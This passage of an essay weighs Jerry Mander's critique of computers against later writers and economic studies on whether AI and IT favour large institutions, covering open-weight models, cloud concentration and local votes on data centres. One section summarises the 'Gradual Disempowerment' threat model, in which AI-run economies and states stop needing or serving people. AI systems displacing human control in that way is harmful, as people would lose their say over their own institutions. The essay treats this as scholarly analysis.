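In the late 1990s Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read a later book by Moravec and was as alarmed as Mander had been. In *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, he doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human. Like Mander, he objected to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) as a group. He also shared Mander's complaint that nobody profits from publicizing the dangers.

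Joy was most frightened that these technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot or an engineered germ that reproduces can get out of control. Building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and large, closely guarded facilities, while he thought a few people would soon be able to build something as destructive with knowledge alone.

Joy's argument is awkward for Mander, who recommended distinguishing tools that a small community can control from those it can't, and trusted the small ones more. Both a solar panel and a homemade pathogen pass that test. Scale determines who can run a technology, and Joy argues that some technologies are frightening because anyone can run them.

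Joy wanted scientists and governments to give up the most dangerous lines of research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty banning them. He admitted that enforcing anything similar for commercial technology would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme, so he was right that inspections would be needed. But the kind of refusal Mander wanted would then depend on a central authority with the power to inspect every laboratory.

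The journalist Karen Hao also worries about large institutions. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires because they take land, water and electricity for data centres, use other people's writing and art for training, and depend on cheap labour. Workers in Kenya earned around two dollars an hour or less to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build filters against such material. Mander had described Silicon Valley's chipmakers moving their pollution to Korea and Southeast Asia. Hao continues that story and adds the workers whose labour goes into the chatbot itself, unseen by its users.

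Hao wants companies to disclose more, workers to have more power, and developers to build smaller systems for particular purposes, but she does not want to abolish AI. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which collected recordings with the speakers' consent, used them to build speech recognition for the Māori language, and kept control of the data. Mander had expected computers to make the Inuit think like oil companies. The Māori project began with the community's wish to keep its language alive, and it is good evidence that a native people can use computers without giving up its own purposes, though it does much less to restrain OpenAI.

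### Institutions that stop needing people

Moravec later described how robots might displace people. In a passage that Joy quotes, he compares this to the joining of North and South America, when northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials. He says that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thinks governments might hold this off for a long while by taxing the robots.

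Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would keep serving people if AI replaced their labor. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and states need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose to competitors that replace them. People then have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence the laws.

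This can happen without any machine rebelling. It only requires each company or ministry to keep up with its competitors, as Mander's grocers did. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but decide less and less. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looks rich.

Mander came close to this in his 1999 lecture. He cited a figure from the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research group, that the 200 largest corporations accounted for about 30 percent of the world's economic activity but employed less than half of one percent of its workers. He used it to dispute the idea that big companies create jobs, arguing that as a company grows, it becomes more efficient to replace thousands of workers with robots and other machines. But the corporations he described still needed people, and he accused them of turning remote peoples into "new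 workers and new consumers". Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that needs neither workers nor consumers, and in which even the owners may end up handing their decisions to AI. Strikes, the old weakness of Mumford's megamachine, would not hurt such an economy.

The argument has to explain why wages kept their share of income through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody had to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do that too. This is a fair reason to expect a break with the past, but not proof of one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another assumption they share, that AI progress continues without interruption. Mander made a similar assumption when he wrote that each stage of technology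 leads inevitably to the next.

Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people are losing and to protect what remains. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

### Refusal and the sacred

Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, is the closest of these critics to Mander. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he draws on Mumford to describe money, state power and technology as one system that uproots people from place, tradition and God. Mander also thought modern society had lost its sense of the sacred, and told *The Sun* that his title referred to the loss of any grounding in the natural world or sense of limits. He admired societies with taboos because taboos let people refuse something before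 building it.

Ingram, who was interviewing Mander, tested this with the case of a mother who had conceived a second child as a bone-marrow donor for a daughter dying of leukaemia. Mander said he wanted a way of life in which such questions "just don't come up". But children would still get leukaemia. A society can decide that some cures are not worth what they require, and Mander would have been more persuasive if he had said so and accepted that some children would die of the disease.

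Kingsnorth's sense of the sacred is Christian, while Mander's came from native peoples and the land. Kingsnorth also goes further than Mander on AI, suggesting that people may be summoning something with a spiritual existence of its own. Nothing in the behaviour of AI systems requires that explanation, and a reader can share his dislike of them without accepting it.

Mander recommends a kind of asceticism in which each person decides which technologies to refuse and keeps to that decision, while some people go further and live outside the system as far as they can. He followed the milder version himself and did not use a computer or appear on television. But he told Ingram that withdrawing from the system lets it continue unchanged, and that people who want to change it have to stay in it.

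## Who gains most, what is at fault, and whether society can refuse

Mander never denied that a small business or a campaign group can get good use out of a computer, but he said that large institutions get more. Evidence that small users benefit doesn't refute him unless it also shows that they gain at least as much as large institutions do.

### Computers and the size of companies

Respectable evidence against Mander appeared in the same year as his book. In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1991) found that the average firm in American industries tended to shrink after its industry invested in information technology, most clearly after two to three years. Computers can make it cheaper to deal with outside suppliers, so a company may buy what it once made itself. But the researchers measured size partly by the number of employees,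 and a company that replaces its clerks with computers gets smaller by that measure even if it sells more.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind that study, later found nearly the reverse. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, used US Census records from 2004 to 2013 to compare firms' spending on information technology per worker with their growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain in a ProMarket article that an extra $60 per worker was associated, on average, with about $1 million more revenue for the firm. The gain in revenue rose with the size of the firm, and the researchers could distinguish it from zero only among larger firms.

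This is probably because a firm pays to develop a system once and can then use it everywhere. The pharmacy chain CVS copied one digital system to 4,000 pharmacies, while an independent pharmacist who paid for a similar system could use it in only one shop. Mander had made this argument about supermarkets and small grocers, but he only guessed at the numbers. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of the market rose from 30 percent in the 1990s to more than 40 percent in the 2010s.

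A growing firm can also afford more computers, so the growth might have come first. To check, the researchers used the share of workers in each industry who do their jobs sitting down, since industries full of desk workers tended to adopt computers earlier and more heavily. The result held, which helps but isn't conclusive, because desk-bound industries such as finance may have become concentrated for other reasons too.

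In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues keep the findings on sales and concentration but call the effects on employment "smaller and more ambiguous". Firms that invest in computers increase their sales without hiring proportionally more workers, so a smaller share of their revenue goes to workers. This gives some support to Mander's claim that the proceeds of automation go to the machines' owners.

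Bessen (2017), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, also found a strong link between industry concentration and computers, specifically proprietary systems that a company keeps to itself. If he is right, big companies gain most from software that their rivals can't get. This claim is narrower than Mander's and suggests that wider access to the same software would help.

### The same question about AI

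Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used résumés and job advertisements to find out how many AI specialists each company employed. They followed 1,052 listed American companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. If one company's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's, a sizeable difference, it had about 19.5 percent more sales growth over the eight years.

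The gain was about 20 percent for the largest third of companies and about 18 percent for the middle third, while the smallest third gained nothing. The researchers think large companies did better because they had more data for the AI to use. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated, though the evidence for this is weaker once the researchers adjust for industry size and wages.

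These results support Mander's argument less than they first appear to. The middle third did almost as well as the top, which he would not have predicted. All the companies were publicly traded, so even the smallest were much larger than a corner shop. Companies that wanted AI in those years also usually had to hire specialists, whereas anyone can now subscribe to a chatbot.

Newer studies have mixed results. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of new firms in China, found that after ChatGPT's release, areas with more AI expertise gained about eight extra firms per quarter. All of the increase came from small firms, and fewer large ones started up. But we can't tell from a count of new firms how many survive or what they sell. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) found that companies patented more after adopting AI, and that the increase was not concentrated among larger companies.

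Large companies do seem quicker to adopt the technology. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found this in 15 countries, and the mix of industries did not explain it. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of listed American companies, the top 5 percent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely than the rest to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations. Among adopters, however, larger companies used it less per employee.

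It may matter more whether a company sells AI or merely uses it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that companies that adopted older kinds of AI did not gain significantly more market power, but companies that patented AI raised their prices further above their costs. It also reports that large incumbents often bought AI start-ups.

Settling the question for AI would require tracking the sales and profits of small private firms and their large rivals since ChatGPT's release, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for earlier computers. Even that would test only part of Mander's claim, which also covered governments and armies, and these have no market share to measure.

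### AI spending, prices and open-weight models

Almost no institution can now afford to build AI. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion between them in 2026 on data centres and other infrastructure, nearly three times as much as two years ago. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five technology companies at up to $828 billion. Mander would have seen these figures as clear evidence for his argument about who gains most from computers.

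But using AI keeps getting cheaper. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites a study that found a yearly drop in price of about 24-fold on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one.

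AI developers also compete with one another. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It reports that eight developers now offer the best-performing model at some price, up from two about three years ago, and that each keeps that position for only a few months.

Small users can also get open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no company can take back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a public closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

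This is the best evidence against Mander's account of computers. A farmer with a free model on a phone does not need a corporation's permission to use it. A model three months behind the best is also good enough for most purposes.

Still, the farmer gains in absolute terms, but not necessarily relative to a large company, which can download the same model and has more data and more branches to use it in. The delay also matters more when people are competing with each other. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cybersecurity, where a defender with an older model may face an attacker with a newer one. Raschka compares only public models, and companies may have had better ones in private for some time.

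The biggest open models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so most small users must rent machines to run them. According to the OECD, three companies had 74 percent of the world's cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the main kind of AI chip. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, found that models were the least concentrated part of the chain and that concentration rose at each step back towards chips and minerals. The OECD also warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more computing per task, so a customer's bill can rise even while prices fall.

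Mander's argument is therefore stronger for the infrastructure than for the models. A good test is who keeps the profits. If the cloud companies can raise their prices once businesses depend on them, free models will have done little to spread power. His comparison with the nuclear reactor will be much weaker if customers can easily switch suppliers.

### Machines, habits and politics

Even if Mander was right about who gains, it does not follow that the machine is at fault. The American political theorist Langdon Winner agreed with much of Mander's diagnosis in his own essay, *Mythinformation* (1984), which appeared in the same issue of *Whole Earth Review* as Mander's. Winner was answering enthusiasts who thought that cheap computers would spread information and, with it, power. He replied that information is not the same as knowledge, and that knowledge is of little use to people who cannot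 act on it. He argued that a personal computer no more makes you a match for the National Security Agency than a hang glider makes you a match for the US Air Force.

Winner expected computers to add to the power of those who already had it, but he thought people could make a country full of computers equal and democratic through deliberate political effort. He objected to the enthusiasts because they expected buying computers to produce democracy as a side effect.

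Mander gave Ingram a good example that supports Winner's side. A Japanese law kept large department stores off the same block as small neighbourhood groceries, and Mander praised it for preserving a small-scale economy. Japanese department stores had computers too, but the law limited what they could do with their advantages. Mander mentioned it because American trade negotiators wanted Japan to drop it. Japan weakened the law in the 1990s and replaced it in 2000, so the example shows that politics can check large companies, though the check may not last.

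Babina and colleagues cite evidence from financial services that giving customers, rather than companies, the rights over their data can encourage new firms to enter the market. If large companies gain most from AI because they own the data, a change in the law could reduce their lead without anyone having to give up computers.

Talbott blames people's habits of thought. He argues that people have long preferred abstractions, quantities and efficient control, especially under the influence of science, and that they built those preferences into the computer. If they threw it away without changing these habits, they would "simply invent a new prison" out of whatever they had to hand. If they changed their habits, the computer's bias would no longer be fixed. Talbott also thinks that people are responsible for the earth and must exercise that responsibility by inventing things, so they can't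 reject technology outright.

This works well for Mander's complaint about quantification but badly for his complaint about centralization. A chain of 4,000 pharmacies saves money by using the same system in every store, however thoughtfully its managers live. People need laws as well as better habits to keep that advantage from turning into control of the market.

Judging by his interview with The Sun, Mander would probably reply to Talbott that machines also change habits. He said that television had a tremendous impact on the Dene and Inuit of northern Canada, who had very different habits of thought from the engineers who invented it. But he also said that they saw the harm sooner than other people did, and that their memory of another way of life gave them a basis for resisting. So their habits did affect what television could do to them, which is much of Talbott's point.

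Mander would probably have replied to Winner that political effort costs money and the other side has more of it. He told Ingram that corporations can spend a billion dollars on advertising to tell people what to think, while an individual can hand out leaflets. This is a serious difficulty, but a political one, as Mander accepted in his 1999 lecture on the global economy.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for human control over AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that a technology determines its own future. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to reorganize their work around it. The last step is usually slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned their factories,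 which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, which would give institutions time to adapt.

They also oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those few. They share Mander's fear of central control but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it. They want many people to have the technology and society to become better at withstanding its misuse.

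The word "normal" would not have reassured Mander. This too is a reconstruction from his texts, but an easy one, since the car and the television were normal technologies and he wanted to be rid of both. A slow change can be harder to refuse than a quick one, because there may never be a day when anybody has to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue well that institutions can shape AI, but the delay they describe helps only if institutions use it.

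On the evidence so far, Winner seems closest to the truth. Computers give large organisations an advantage, and laws can make it larger or smaller. One could test this by comparing countries that have the same computers but different rules on competition and data. If large companies gained an equally large lead in all of them, Mander would have a strong case that the advantage comes from the technology itself.

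### Using a computer and wishing it did not exist

Ingram objected to Mander's argument on practical grounds. Even if corporations and armies benefit most from computers, she saw no reason for environmentalists to forgo the benefits entirely, because a little resistance was better than none.

Mander replied that he had said there should be no television at all, but had not told campaigners to stay off it. He thought one could also say there should be no computers. Whether a campaigner should use an existing machine is a separate question from whether society should have it, so his position is consistent, just as someone can drive to work and still vote for a party that wants to close the roads to cars.

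Mander's distinction is also more generous than his earlier criticism of the bioregionalists for planning a computer network. If big institutions are going to have computers anyway, a campaign that gives up its own loses their small benefit without preventing any of the harm. Mander accepts this, but his argument then depends entirely on a collective decision, and he had to explain how a society could make one.

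Ingram pointed out that many people would call it fascist to forbid something before anyone had developed it. Mander agreed they would, and said this attitude kept society on a path that was hard to turn back from. His reply doesn't address the worry about who gets to do the forbidding, and a public vote would be a better answer to it.

He told her that society had no mechanism for hearing the bad news about a technology and no controls on invention. This was an exaggeration even then. Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the good and bad effects of new technologies. But the office could only give advice, and Congress closed it in 1995.

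Mander's own career provides a stronger counterexample. Ingram credits his advertisements with helping to block the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971, before one had flown. People heard about the harms in advance and their representatives said no, which is what Mander wanted. However, the airliner needed public money, so its opponents had a specific vote to win, whereas companies could sell personal computers without asking Congress. The American decision also didn't stop Britain and France from flying Concorde.

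### The data centre votes

In November 2026, Americans in some places voted on data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. If Mander meant that the public can never hear the bad news or act on it, these votes refute him, because residents can reject a data centre after hearing the case against it. But the votes decide only where companies put their computers. A town that rejects a data centre keeps the water the centre would have used, and its residents can keep using chatbots that run somewhere else. The company can look for another town, as Mander said corporations do when a community becomes inconvenient.

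If enough places refused, companies could run out of sites to build on or have to pay much more for them. They would then have less computing power, and AI would spread more slowly. Local votes are far from having that effect, because other states and countries may welcome the money.

Voters who reject a data centre may not object to AI. A person who uses it all day may still not want a higher electricity bill. A local vote concerns a building's effects on the neighbourhood, while Mander wanted people to judge a technology's effects on work, power and their dealings with nature before they came to rely on it. A proper test of his claim would be a public vote against a profitable use of AI, regardless of where the computers were, followed by several years in which competitors elsewhere could still use it.
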